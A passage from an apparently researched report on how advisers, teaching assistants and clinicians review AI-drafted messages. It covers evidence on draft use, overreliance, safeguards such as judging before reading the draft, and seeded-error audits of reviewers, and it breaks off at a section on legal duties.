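The Michigan assistants had to comment on every essay. In *AI Assistance for Discretionary Work*, Mahinpei, Dean and colleagues (2026) studied a machine learning course at Princeton University where comments on homework were optional and rare. In autumn 2025, 11 teaching assistants graded four homework assignments by 88 students. After grading an answer, the teaching assistant clicked a button, and for a randomly chosen half of the answers, a comment drafted by OpenAI's o4-mini appeared, which they could use, edit or ignore. The same teaching assistant graded all answers to a given question, so differences between graders could not distort the comparison.

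The assistants commented on 458 of the 1,410 answers that came with a draft (32%), a rate 10.8 percentage points higher than without a draft. They also spent an average of 10.6 seconds longer on each answer after grading it, which works out to about 98 seconds for each additional comment.

Several assistants said in interviews that the drafts gave them something to start from, which may be why the drafts helped. The study compared the drafts with no draft, so a reminder or a fixed template might have produced part of the increase. Some assistants also saved good drafts and reused them on other answers, possibly including answers in the comparison group, which would make the measured effect too small.

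| Homework | Comments that used the draft | Similarity between comment and draft | Answers whose grade the assistant would reconsider |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59.8% | 0.61 | 5.1% |
| 2 | 78.4% | 0.66 | 1.1% |
| 3 | 43.1% | 0.53 | 6.3% |
| 4 | 33.8% | 0.62 | 3.1% |
| **All** | **54.2%** | **0.60** | **3.9%** |

Draft use rose on the second assignment and then fell by more than half. The assistants also wrote fewer comments as the semester went on, with or without drafts, but drafts raised the comment rate by 8 to 13 points on every assignment. One assistant said they ignored the drafts near the end of the semester just to get the grading done.

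The similarity score, ROUGE-L, is based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, and identical texts score 1. An average of 0.60 suggests that assistants reused much of the wording and changed the rest. It could also come from a mixture of exact copies and comments written from scratch, because the average includes comments by assistants who said they had not used the draft.

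The 54.2% in the table covers only answers the assistants commented on. They used about 18% of all 1,410 drafts, close to the rate among clinicians at Stanford. Graduate assistants used the draft in 82% of their comments and undergraduates in 41%, yet the graduates rated the drafts less useful.

For 3.9% of the answers, assistants said they would have given a lower grade after seeing the draft. Several recalled missing errors that were described in the drafts. In these cases, the draft could serve as a check on the assistant's grading because the assistant had already chosen a grade. Nobody verified that the lower grades would have been right.

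Three course experts then compared 105 pairs of comments without knowing which came from the group with access to drafts. The comments in each pair were on answers to the same question that had received the same score. The experts preferred the comment from the group with drafts in 65 pairs and the other comment in four, and had no preference in 36. Most preferences were mild, and the usual reason was that the preferred comment was more specific. Students rated the two kinds of comment almost equally useful, at about 3.5 out of 5. The study did not test whether the extra comments helped anyone learn.

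More comments help only students who act on them. Alsaiari, Lodge and colleagues (2026), in *Making AI-Generated Feedback Matter*, followed 13,037 university students who received AI feedback directly. The estimated probability that a student would take up the comments was 14.1% when the software only displayed them, and 26.2% when it asked students to select suggestions and judge their relevance before discussing them with a chatbot. The groups were successive cohorts, not randomly assigned, so other changes may have contributed to the difference. Still, an adviser may do more good by following up with students than by correcting the draft.

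### Why missed errors and better outcomes can coexist

In the experiment by Biro and colleagues, physicians missed two-thirds of the wrong drafts. The two university trials don't contradict this, because the researchers didn't plant errors in the suggestions or count how many wrong ones reached students. Good suggestions can raise the average result even if reviewers miss many bad ones, as happened with the caseworkers in Los Angeles.

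The assistants' task also made errors easier to catch. In Michigan, each suggestion concerned one point on the rubric, and the software highlighted the sentences behind it, so the assistant had to decide whether those sentences made the point. Omissions were visible because each point had its own line on the screen. A physician reviewing a drafted message has to read the whole message and work out which sentence might be wrong or what is missing.

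The Michigan assistants had also earned top grades in the course, trained for a semester in giving feedback and met weekly to agree on standards. The Princeton assistants had usually graded many answers to the same question. They graded each answer against a rubric before they saw the draft, so they were comparing the draft with a judgement they had already made.

Mistakes also do less harm in this setting. A student loses a few minutes if a comment asks for an explanation the essay already gives, but Lena may lose her financial aid if a message wrongly tells her that dropping statistics won't affect it.

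An adviser who opens a drafted message to Lena usually has no rubric and may not have thought about her case yet. A university could supply a short rubric with lines for the deadline, the financial aid rule and her other commitments. The Michigan results suggest this might help, but no one has tested it with advising messages.

### Reading takes time too

Hospitals adopted drafted replies largely to reduce the time clinicians spend on messages. In one of the first tests, at the University of California San Diego in the summer of 2023, Tai-Seale and colleagues randomly assigned 25 physicians to get drafts immediately and 27 to get them three weeks later. Another 70 physicians, who had not volunteered, served as a further comparison group.

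Across 10,679 replies, drafts increased reading time by 21.8% and the length of replies by 17.9%. Writing time fell by 5.9%, but this change could be due to chance. Before the trial, a typical message took about 26 seconds to read and 70 seconds to answer, so that is roughly 6 more seconds of reading and 4 fewer of writing.

In one example from the trial, the physician still had to do the medical thinking. A patient had written about elbow pain, and the draft mentioned an X-ray or physical therapy. The physician kept the draft's opening pleasantry, which was about the patient's knee, but replaced the elbow advice, writing that an X-ray was unlikely to show much without an injury and that an examination should come first.

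Models write better prose than they did in 2023, but that does not remove this work. Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026) examined the work in *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, using 146,000 conversations between patients and clinicians at a large American health system. They used nearly all of the conversations to train models and tested the drafts on three sets of 100 to 300 messages. Software compared each draft with a reply that a clinician had written and estimated how much editing it would take to turn the draft into that reply. No clinician edited the drafts in live use.

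The software counts the content that matches (M), the content the clinician would have to add (A) and the content the clinician would have to delete (D):

estimated reduction in editing = 2M ÷ (2M + A + D)

Suppose a draft has ten sentences and the clinician wants to send four, two of which are already in the draft. The clinician keeps two sentences (M = 2), adds two (A = 2) and deletes eight (D = 8), which makes ten changes. Deleting the whole draft and writing all four sentences would take 14 changes, so the estimated reduction is 4 ÷ 14, or 29%.

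But a clinician who started from a blank page would only have to write four sentences. A "29% reduction in editing" could therefore still mean more work than having no draft, depending on how long the clinician takes to read the ten sentences and decide which to remove.

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro achieved the study's largest reduction, 26%, with a prompt that described what clinicians' replies usually contain. On average, its drafts included 43% of what the clinicians wrote, but only 20% of the drafts' content matched the clinicians' replies. Newer models might do better, but only up to a point, because clinicians also differ from one another. When the researchers used one clinician's reply as the draft for another, the reduction was 24%. Much of the editing would therefore remain even if a model wrote as well as a colleague, unless it also learned what each clinician prefers to say.

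The drafts also differed from clinicians' replies in purpose. Questions about symptoms appeared in 36% of clinicians' replies but in 2% of drafts from small models with a basic prompt. Treatment plans appeared in 82% of those drafts and 19% of clinicians' replies. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (July 2026) describes a 32-year-old woman who took a drug for acid reflux and complained of constant nausea. The draft suggested that the medication might require a change in diet. The physician instead asked whether she could be pregnant, a question that cutting the draft could not have produced.

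Dartmouth's article warns that physicians may spend longer editing such drafts than writing their own. That is plausible, but the study measured text rather than time. The researchers plan to time clinicians in later work. Tim Burdick, a family physician who worked on the study, guesses that drafts help substantially only when less than 30% of the content needs editing.

Staff often feel that drafts save time even when measurements don't show it. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that time savings were inconsistent, but that many clinicians felt less burdened. Pham, Swaminathan and colleagues (2026), in *Benefits and Barriers to Human-AI Teaming for Crisis Counseling*, surveyed 56 counsellors at a crisis hotline in India who could request drafts while chatting with clients. 80.4% of the counsellors said the tool made them more efficient, and 78.6%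 said it reduced their stress. The researchers did not time the counsellors or measure client outcomes, and they surveyed only people who had used the tool for at least a month. Lower stress would be valuable in that job even if replies took just as long. But one newer counsellor preferred to write alone in high-risk cases because waiting for the draft took too long.

For student advising, time per message may be the wrong measure of whether drafts save time. If advisers would not otherwise have written to a student, even a quick review adds to their work, as it did at Princeton. The Arizona Online coaches sent far more emails once they had drafts, so they may have spent more time on email overall even if each one took less.

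### Reviewed drafts against unreviewed ones

These trials test whether drafts are useful by comparing staff who have them with staff who don't. To test the review itself, researchers would have to send some recipients reviewed drafts and others the same drafts unreviewed.

A British trial came close to doing this. The LearnLM Team at Google and Eedi (2025), in *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students*, studied 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 who used an online mathematics platform. The researchers randomly assigned each pupil to get either written hints or tutoring by chat after a wrong answer. They then randomly assigned each chat to a human tutor alone or to Google's LearnLM model. Human tutors reviewed all 3,617 messages that LearnLM drafted and sent 74.4% of them unedited, close to the acceptance rate in Tutoria.

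| Pupils who answered correctly | Written hint | Human tutor alone | Reviewed AI drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same question, second attempt | 65.4% | 91.2% | 93.0% |
| First question on the next topic | 56.2% | 60.7% | 66.2% |

The 5.5-point advantage over human tutors on the next topic may be zero, since its 95% credible interval runs from −1.4 to 12.4 points. Tutors edited most often for pacing (44.3% of edits), because the model tended to keep asking questions after a pupil had understood and wanted to move on. Another 19.5% of edits changed the tone.

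The tutors found only five factual errors, but they were reviewing the messages they had edited or rewritten, so the count excludes any errors in messages they had approved. If errors were that rare, the tutors' main contribution was noticing when a pupil had had enough. The trial can't show whether this helped pupils learn, because no group received LearnLM's messages unreviewed. Eedi's *Launched* describes a second trial, with results due in summer 2026. The trial's stated questions include what AI adds to human tutoring, but they don't cover the effect of having people review the AI's messages.

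In two other studies, no one reviewed any of the AI text. *StudentBench* (2026) compared AI tutoring, human tutoring and no tutoring for the GRE, an American graduate admission test, and found equivalent gains from the AI and human tutors. *Generative AI offers more, but students revise less* compared teachers' and AI feedback on essays by 70 graduate students.

| Trial | Staff alone | Reviewed drafts | Unreviewed AI text |
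|---|---|---|---|
| Economics essays, Michigan | Yes | Yes | No |
| Homework comments, Princeton | Yes | Yes | No |
| Patient messages, San Diego | Yes | Yes | No |
| School mathematics, UK | Yes | Yes | No |
| GRE tutoring | Yes | No | Yes |
| Graduate students' essays | Yes | No | Yes |

A few studies compare people working with AI to AI alone. Mahinpei and colleagues cite Pahi and colleagues (2024), who found that feedback teaching assistants produced with AI outperformed feedback from either alone. They also cite two tutoring studies in which pupils learned more with human tutors and AI than with AI alone. Borchers and colleagues cite a study of second-language writing in which combined teacher and AI feedback improved coherence and grammar more than either alone.

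These results support keeping a person involved, but a person who tutors or adds comments does more than review. Pupils in the tutoring studies may have benefited from the extra human attention, which an adviser who reads a draft for half a minute and clicks "approve" does not provide.

A university could make the missing comparison between reviewed and unreviewed advice using low-risk messages, such as reminders about the tutoring centre. It would review a random half, send the rest directly, and compare what students did next and how many complained or received wrong information. The Michigan researchers also call for a comparison with unreviewed feedback. Their assistants spent about as long commenting with the model's suggestions as without them. Sending the model's comments directly would have saved nearly all of that time, but no one knows how much of the 5-point improvement would have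 remained.

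## Which working arrangements keep the decision with the adviser?

Lena's adviser can resolve to read every draft carefully, but may not manage it with forty in the queue. In *The limits of clinician vigilance as an AI safety bulwark*, Adler-Milstein, Redelmeier and Wachter (2024) argue that vigilance is an unreliable safeguard and suggest ways to design systems that support it. A university can change when the adviser sees a draft, what appears beside it and how much work it takes to send it.

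| Safeguard | Failure it addresses | Closest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Adviser records a judgement before seeing the draft | Anchoring | Academic advisers (too few to tell), physicians, veterinary radiologists |
| Final text box starts empty | Sending text unread | Teaching assistants, as one part of a larger tool |
| Draft split into separate claims | Errors hidden in fluent prose | Teaching assistants, as one part of a larger tool; users of AI agents |
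| Data and sources beside the text | Unsupported statements | Members of the public answering factual questions |
| Note on missing information | Omissions and false certainty | Opinions of eight academic advisers |
| No draft when sources are insufficient | Invented answers | Opinions of eight academic advisers |
| Some cases go straight to a person | A draft that frames a sensitive case wrongly | Opinions of eight academic advisers |
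| Limit on reviews per hour | Hurried checking | Airport security staff |

Only the Berkeley study of students choosing a major measured how one of these safeguards affected academic advisers' decisions, and it was too small to show an effect either way. A university has to infer the likely effects of the rest from studies of other tasks, from opinions, or from tools that combined several safeguards.

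### Judging the case before reading the draft

With this safeguard, Lena's adviser first sees her quizzes, assignments, logins and earlier grades, but not the draft. The adviser chooses an action, such as "stay and catch up", "consider dropping" or "talk to her first", and types a short reason. Then the draft appears. Researchers call features like this cognitive forcing functions, because they make people think about a task before they accept an answer.

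*To Trust or to Think* (2021) tested three of them with 199 people recruited online. The participants looked at pictures of meals and chose which ingredient to replace to reduce the carbohydrates, and what to replace it with. A simulated AI system gave suggestions, 75% of which were correct. Some participants saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others had to decide first, click a button to see the suggestion, or wait 30 seconds for it. When the system had picked the wrong ingredient, the participants' own picks were as follows:

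| | Followed the wrong suggestion | Picked the right ingredient |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestion shown immediately | 64% | 8% |
| Any of the three forcing functions | 48% | 27% |
| No AI | | 49% |

When the AI was wrong, forcing functions more than tripled people's correct answers compared with immediate suggestions, but people with no AI still did much better. Across all questions, the groups with forcing functions and with immediate suggestions did about equally well (57% and 56% correct), and people without AI did worse (42%). Participants found the forcing functions more complex to use. Results for the three forcing functions did not differ significantly, so the study doesn't show that deciding first works better than a simple delay.

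Whether professionals judge before or after seeing the AI's answer also affects their decisions. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, asked 19 veterinary radiologists to check each of 40 dog X-rays for 33 possible findings. Those who recorded a provisional answer first agreed with the AI less often than those who saw its answers immediately, whether the AI was right or wrong. They rarely changed their provisional answers. When they disagreed with the AI, they were also less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion. Judging first reduced anchoring to the AI's answers, but it may have made the radiologists more attached to their own.

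Advisers who stick to their own first opinion lose accuracy if the AI is usually better. In a randomised trial, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, had 70 physicians diagnose written cases with a language model. Physicians who answered first scored 75% before they consulted the model and 82% afterwards. Those who could use it from the start scored 85%. The 3-point difference could be due to chance, but the second group did significantly better on the final diagnosis and next steps, by 8.9 points. The model working alone scored at least as well as either group, so the physicians had little to gain from sticking to their own first opinion.

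The method may also fail to reduce bias. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study with 373 participants in which AI recommendations biased judgements of psychiatric patients' risk of violence, and three forcing functions failed to reduce that bias. They were least effective for people who don't enjoy effortful thinking.

For advising, these results favour judging first on questions where the adviser may know something the model doesn't, such as whether Lena should drop the course. They give no reason to make the adviser guess the deadline first. The Princeton teaching assistants worked in a similar order, grading each answer before a draft appeared, but the trial did not compare this with showing them the draft earlier.

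The software should also keep the adviser's judgement out of the drafting prompt. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, the prompt included the physicians' answers and an instruction to analyse the case independently first, but the model's analysis still seemed to lean towards those answers. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) indicates that such input can make a model's advice better or worse. If the model just repeats the adviser's view, its agreement is worthless as a second opinion. The prompt should still include facts, such as that Lena works on Thursday afternoons, but not her adviser's opinion that she should stay in the course.

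The radiologists who judged first took no longer than the others. The physicians took 57 seconds longer per case, but this difference could be due to chance. It rose to 92 seconds when the researchers excluded those who had not followed the instructions. An extra minute on each of 40 drafts would add 40 minutes to an adviser's work.

### Asking questions about the draft

An interface can also show the reasoning behind a draft and ask questions about it. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, tried this with 214 people recruited online. GPT-4o had prepared a plan and a draft for each of five writing tasks, and the researchers had made it include errors for three of the tasks. One group identified the assumptions behind each step of the plan from a list that included a false one. Another said how the result would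 change if a key step were different. A third group answered both kinds of question, and a control group answered neither.

People who looked for assumptions accepted faulty work least often, and those who answered what-if questions accepted it most often. The difference between these two groups was significant, but neither differed significantly from the control group, so the experiment doesn't show that either kind of question is better than asking nothing. Participants rated the what-if questions as more helpful, so a university that relied on its advisers' preferences might choose the less effective kind.

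A regression that adjusted for differences between participants ranked the four groups in reverse order, with the assumptions group the least accurate. It also reversed the difference between tasks with and without errors. Both reversals could have occurred if wrong answers were coded as right ones in the regression. Whatever the cause, the conflicting results are weak support for adding questions to an adviser's screen.

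The experiment is still closer to advising than most earlier studies of overreliance, which mainly used multiple-choice decisions, according to *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026). If a university does add a question, it should concern something the adviser might know, because an adviser may answer yes to "Have you checked this draft?" without having checked it. Asking "This draft assumes that Lena is free on Thursday at 4 p.m. Is she?" could have exposed the problem with the review session.

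### An empty box and separate claims

A finished draft in the message box takes only one click to send. FeedbackWriter, the Michigan tool for commenting on essays, leaves the comment box and score empty, so students receive only what a teaching assistant has chosen to enter. The teaching assistant can still select text without reading it. If the screen had an "insert all" button, sending unread text would take just one more click than sending a prefilled draft.

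FeedbackWriter also divides its suggestions by rubric item. Before the researchers built it, they watched five experienced assistants work for 20 one-hour sessions. *AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions* reports that searching an essay for the relevant sentences was especially time-consuming. The tool therefore highlights them. The assistant can move incorrect highlighting and use a checkbox to reverse the model's judgement of whether the essay makes the point. The assistants said this made mistakes easy to find and correct. The trial tested the whole tool, so it can't show how much the empty boxes or the separate suggestions contributed to students' better revisions.

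Lena's faulty draft could appear in the same form. One line would read "You have missed two of the five quizzes," with the gradebook entry beside it. Another would read "You can drop statistics until Friday without affecting your financial aid," with the aid rule beside it. An adviser could then reject the second sentence without rewriting the rest.

Listing the points to check doesn't guarantee that people check them better. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) designed a screen that listed a task's requirements and an AI agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it and felt more confident, but were not meaningfully more accurate. By contrast, *AI Watchdog* cites a study of data analysis in which people verified AI work better when the software divided it into editable subgoals and assumptions.

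Each line may help only if it leads to a check that could reveal the error. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with an AI agent that sometimes produced hidden defects. They were often highly confident while missing the defects, because their checks were too general to expose them or they misread the evidence. For Lena's message, comparing "two of the five" with the gradebook is a more specific check than rereading for tone.

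A list of the draft's claims doesn't show what the draft left out, so the university also needs a list of required points, such as how dropping a course affects financial aid. Someone has to write that list and keep it up to date. Splitting a message can also make it read like a form, which is a reason to let the adviser write the opening and put the sentences together.

### Explanations, sources and inconsistencies

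Showing evidence beside a claim helps only if people use it. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 308 American adults. Each answered eight difficult factual questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. Each question appeared with an answer from a fictional assistant called Theta. Participants did not know that half of Theta's answers were wrong. The answers came with a paragraph of explanation, three links to sources, both or neither.

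| Shown with Theta's answer | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

The researchers chose questions that most people get wrong, so people who saw only an answer agreed with wrong answers more than right ones. The useful comparison is therefore within each column. Explanations increased agreement with both right and wrong answers. Sources reduced agreement with wrong answers by 10 points and seemed to increase agreement with right ones by 6 points, although that increase could be due to chance. When people saw both explanations and sources, they agreed with wrong answers almost as much as when they saw neither.

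The effect of sources is surprising because 189 of the 308 participants never opened one. When Theta was wrong, participants who opened a source answered correctly 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% when they had sources but didn't open them. More careful people may have been more likely to open a source, which could explain part of the difference. Participants also spent about two minutes on questions where they opened a source, compared with one minute on those where they didn't.

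The links in this experiment were real, relevant and mostly accurate, yet when Theta was wrong, participants were more confident with links than without them (5.43 out of 7, compared with 4.92). Links that didn't support the answer could also make a wrong answer look better researched.

Participants agreed with wrong answers 69.7% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83.3% of the time when it was consistent. One explanation stated that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which would make the share about half. Only three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained a contradiction, so differences between the questions could account for part of the gap. Kim and colleagues suggest that software could find and highlight contradictions. In Lena's case, it could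 highlight "two of the five quizzes" in the draft because the gradebook shows three missed quizzes.

Sources and visible contradictions lowered reliance on wrong answers, while explanations raised reliance on right and wrong answers alike. Radiologists who made their own judgment first relied less on all answers. None of these studies tested people reviewing drafted advice, and advisers who know the rules may make better use of a source than someone answering a trivia question.

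Most people don't click links, so an adviser's screen should show the relevant sentence of the aid rule, not just a link to a 40-page policy. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that Theta's explanations did not describe how the sources supported the answer. Quoting the rule beside the claim would show that connection and make checking quick. In five studies that *AI Watchdog* cites, explanations reduced overreliance only when checking them took less effort than doing the task without help.

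The structured output needs more care. Lena's gradebook entry is evidence for a claim about her quizzes, but her SHAP table explains a prediction and could increase trust in it even if it is wrong. The plain record is enough unless the draft describes the prediction. Another possibility is to show the evidence for and against both staying in statistics and dropping it, without recommending either. That would fit the earlier experiment on judging whether statements were true, in which people did better with the evidence alone than with the system's verdict.

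### When the software should not draft

Some drafts are risky even when the evidence on the screen is good, because it is incomplete. The software can list what it could not find in a private note to the adviser, as AdvisorX does. For Lena, the note might read "Working hours unknown. No record of a conversation about dropping the course." The note should name the missing fact, because a standard warning that "AI can make mistakes" gives the adviser nothing to look up. If every draft has five notes, advisers will probably stop reading them, so the software should list only missing facts that could change the recommendation.

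The software should not draft advice when an essential fact is missing. A university could require a current aid rule and the student's credit total before the model writes anything about dropping a course. If either were missing, the adviser would see the question, the facts on file and an empty reply box. Some students would then wait longer for answers the model would have got right. Most of the Tufts advisers wanted the tool to decline to answer when no source had the answer, but nobody has measured how many errors this would prevent.

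Other cases should go to a person because of what is at stake, even if the records are complete. If a message is about a death, a threat of self-harm or the loss of financial aid, the adviser should see it without a draft from the model. The Tufts advisers' reluctance to delegate the case of a student at risk of failing supports this, although it is a preference and not a measured benefit.

Suppose four of the adviser's forty cases go straight to a person, and each takes ten minutes instead of three. That adds 28 minutes to the day. If the routing rule is too broad, the adviser may have to hurry through the remaining 36 drafts to make up the time.

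### How many drafts an hour?

European Union rules allow airport security staff to inspect X-ray images of baggage for only 20 minutes at a time. Buser (2023), in *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints*, found that staff in a laboratory could keep up their performance for an hour, with or without breaks. In a four-month study at an airport, the share of test items that staff detected fell over time only when they had to inspect many images per minute.

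This suggests limiting the number of drafts per hour before limiting the length of a session. The inference is loose because inspecting a bag takes seconds and involves little reading. ICO's *Human review*, guidance from Britain's data protection regulator, also recommends giving reviewers a manageable caseload, but does not specify a number.

A university can work out its own limit by timing advisers while they make every check on a sample of drafts. If a full check takes three minutes, an adviser can review at most 20 drafts an hour. At that pace, the roughly 700 emails a week from Arizona Online's pilot would take 35 hours of staff time, nearly a full-time job. When the queue exceeds the limit, the university can send students with simple needs a standard message that staff have already approved, because raising the limit would leave advisers too little time to make every check.

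### Testing the review with seeded errors

All of these safeguards could be in place and still fail. *On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (2025) distinguishes going through a checklist, with items such as whether reviewers have been trained and whether a stop button exists, from observing whether reviewers detect and override wrong outputs. To observe this, a university needs drafts it knows are wrong. Finding them among real drafts is slow, because if 2% are wrong, someone has to check about 4,600 to find 92. In a seeded-error audit, the university instead writes the wrong drafts itself and adds them to the queue.

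Every day, airport software projects images of guns, knives and bombs onto X-rays of passengers' bags and records whether staff notice. *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) analysed nearly 1.2 million such tests of 728 staff at one European airport. Results on the projected images predicted how well staff detected real prohibited items that testers tried to smuggle past them. A similar audit of advisers, using drafts with planted errors, could be informative, though nobody has shown that results on such drafts predict how advisers handle real mistakes.

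The errors have to be realistic. Airport staff in an earlier study thought about a third of the projected images looked unnatural, and an adviser who spots a fake by its odd style has not checked its content. The best source is the office's own record of past mistakes. *Known Good, Known Bad* (2026) proposes working out the right answer independently, keeping a verified version and then introducing a single known change. For advising, a second adviser would confirm that a draft is correct, and the auditor would then change one thing:

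- a value, such as two missed quizzes instead of three
- a rule, such as the wrong deadline for dropping a course
- an omission, such as a missing warning about financial aid
- a recommendation that conflicts with a note in the student's file

The software must block seeded drafts from being sent. A label that only the auditor sees is not enough, because a colleague might clear the queue or export it to another system. The auditor should first test the block with drafts addressed to staff. As soon as the adviser approves, edits or discards a seeded draft, the screen should reveal the test and show the error. Otherwise the adviser might remember the false deadline and repeat it to a real student. Airport staff who detect a projected item get immediate feedback and then inspect the bag again without the item. An office can reduce the risk by using invented students with complete records.

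The audit also needs sound drafts, because an adviser who rewrites everything will catch many errors by accident. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) describes monitoring an AI system as signal detection, in which a person has to distinguish signs of a problem from everything else. The audit's results therefore have to include needless changes as well as errors caught. A second adviser, without knowing who edited the sound drafts, can compare them with the verified versions and count harmful changes separately from harmless ones, such as a warmer greeting.

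*Known Good, Known Bad* also recommends comparing the share of errors advisers catch in ordinary work with the share they catch in an explicit audit, when they know to look for errors. If they catch 40% in ordinary work and 80% in the audit, they mostly know the rules but aren't checking. If they catch only 45% in the audit, they probably need better information on the screen.

### How many seeded drafts?

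A catch rate is a proportion, so its approximate 95% margin of error is

margin = 1.96 × √(*c*(1 − *c*) ÷ *n*)

where *c* is the true catch rate and *n* is the number of seeded drafts. With a true rate of 0.60 and 20 drafts, the margin is 1.96 × √(0.24 ÷ 20), or about 0.21. An office that caught 12 of 20 errors could have a true rate anywhere from about 39% to 81%.

| Seeded drafts | Margin at a true catch rate of 0.60 |
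|---|---|
| 20 | ±0.21 |
| 50 | ±0.14 |
| 92 | ±0.10 |
| 369 | ±0.05 |

Halving the margin of error takes four times as many drafts. Comparing two periods takes more drafts than measuring one. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 0.60 to 0.75 after a change to the screen, an office needs about 150 seeded drafts before the change and 150 after it. These figures assume independent results. Showing the same seeded draft to ten advisers reveals less about the range of errors than using ten different drafts.

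Suppose an office seeds 92 drafts, 23 of each type, and gets these invented results:

| Error | Caught | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong value | 19 of 23 | 83% |
| Wrong rule | 14 of 23 | 61% |
| Omission | 8 of 23 | 35% |
| Unsuitable recommendation | 14 of 23 | 61% |
| **All** | **55 of 92** | **60%** |

The most useful finding is that advisers miss most omissions, which the overall rate would hide. The margin of error for each type of error is about 15 to 20 points, so the difference between wrong values and omissions is clear, but the difference between wrong values and wrong rules could be due to chance. The office should start by adding the required points to the screen.

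Spoiling a sound draft is rarer and takes more drafts to measure. If advisers spoil 2% of sound drafts, estimating that rate to within one percentage point takes about 750 sound drafts. An office can use ordinary drafts for this, because a second adviser has to check only those the first adviser changed.

At the airport in the study, 2.9% of bags contained a projected item. An office that handles 700 drafts a week and seeds 3% of them would have 21 seeded drafts a week and reach 92 in a little over four weeks. A higher rate would reach 92 sooner, but people detect frequent targets better than rare ones, so the result would overstate the office's usual detection rate.

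Rating individual advisers takes far longer. Buser and colleagues found that about 100 tests per person gave a reliability of 0.7, meaning 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between staff. If a score has consequences for the person, they recommend at least 0.8 and ideally more than 0.9, which would take about 170 and 390 tests by the formula they use. An adviser who handles 100 drafts a week would see three seeded ones, so 170 tests would take more than a year. The numbers for advisers could differ, but a ranking based on five or ten seeded drafts would be mostly noise.

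### Consent and the feeling of surveillance

Advisers may object that a manager who plants errors in the drafts they review is trying to catch them out. They have some grounds, since some airports reward or penalise staff according to their results on similar tests. An adviser who fears punishment may also edit every draft heavily, which wastes time and can spoil sound advice.

Ratwani, one of the researchers behind the test in which physicians missed most of the wrong drafts, answered a similar objection in Healthcare Innovation's *Merging AI Risk Management Into Patient Safety Reporting*. He said the point was to show that people are generally poor at this kind of task, not to say "aha, physician, we got you!" An audit can likewise treat a missed error as a fault in the arrangement, because retraining one adviser will not solve the problem if eight out of ten miss the same omission.

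Staff can agree to the audit without knowing which drafts are fake. The airport's staff knew the software was testing them. Before starting, a university should tell advisers how often it will plant errors, what it will record, who will see the results and when it will delete them. It should agree these terms with staff representatives, since an employee may not feel free to refuse a manager's request. The university can show individual results only to the adviser concerned and give managers the rates for the whole office. Advisers should also be able to keep their results out of any published research.

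Telling staff about the audit will probably make them more careful, so the measured catch rate may be higher than it was before. That extra care is part of the benefit if seeding is permanent, but if the audit lasts only one month, the office should expect its usual rate to be lower than the measured one. At three minutes each, 92 seeded drafts take advisers about four and a half hours, which the office should allow for in its caseload targets.

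An office that can't get agreement could run the test in a training session with volunteers. That avoids secrecy and any risk to real students, but people who know they are being tested that day will be more alert than usual.

### A workflow for Lena

No one has tested the following combination as a whole. On Monday morning, the predictive model flags Lena. The software checks her file for any mention of a bereavement, a crisis or anything else that should go directly to a person, and finds nothing. It also confirms that it has the current aid rule and her credit total, which it needs before drafting anything about dropping the course.

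Lena's adviser opens the case and sees the three missed quizzes, the two late assignments, the weekly logins and the B+ average, but no draft. The adviser also sees a note that Lena's working hours are unknown, remembers that Lena mentioned a new Thursday afternoon job, adds this to the file and chooses "talk to her first". The software saves that choice but sends the model only the fact about the job.

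The draft then appears as four separate claims beside an empty message box:

| Claim | Evidence on the screen | Adviser |
|---|---|---|
| You have missed three of the five quizzes | Gradebook entries | Keeps it |
| Friday is the last day to drop statistics | Academic calendar | Keeps it |
| Dropping it would put you below the credit minimum for your aid | Sentence from the aid rule; Lena's credit total | Keeps it |
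| Come to a tutoring session on Wednesday at 4 p.m. | Tutoring centre timetable | Leaves it out for now |

The last suggestion is sensible, and it fits around Lena's job. But the adviser has already decided to talk to her first, and does not yet know whether she has trouble with the material or just with her hours. The adviser writes the message using the other three claims:

> Dear Lena,
>
> You told me last week about your new job. You have missed three of the five statistics quizzes, and I wondered whether your shifts are part of the reason. Friday is the last day to drop the course, but dropping it would put you below the credit minimum for your financial aid. Could we talk on Wednesday before you decide?

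The review takes four minutes, one more than the office allows on average. Later that morning, the adviser approves a message explaining to a student named Marcus how to drop a chemistry course. The software does not send it. The screen shows that Marcus is invented and that the draft left out the effect on his financial aid. The office's count of missed omissions goes up by one, without recording the adviser's name.

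## Who answers for the advice, and what does the law require?

Suppose Lena's adviser had approved the draft that wrongly told her she could drop statistics without affecting her financial aid, and she had then lost it. Lena would probably complain to the adviser, whose name was on the message. But under European and British data protection law, the university is responsible for how it uses her data. The adviser's review changes the university's legal duties only if the system is making a decision with serious consequences for her and the adviser has real influence over that decision.

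Most of the advising offices studied so far are American, and these laws usually don't apply to them. But the law firm Arnold & Porter explains in its briefing *The UK ICO's New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code of Practice* (2026) that the UK rules can cover an organisation with no presence in the country if it offers AI-enabled services to people there. An American online university that recruits British students could therefore have to follow them.

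### When the score is already the decision

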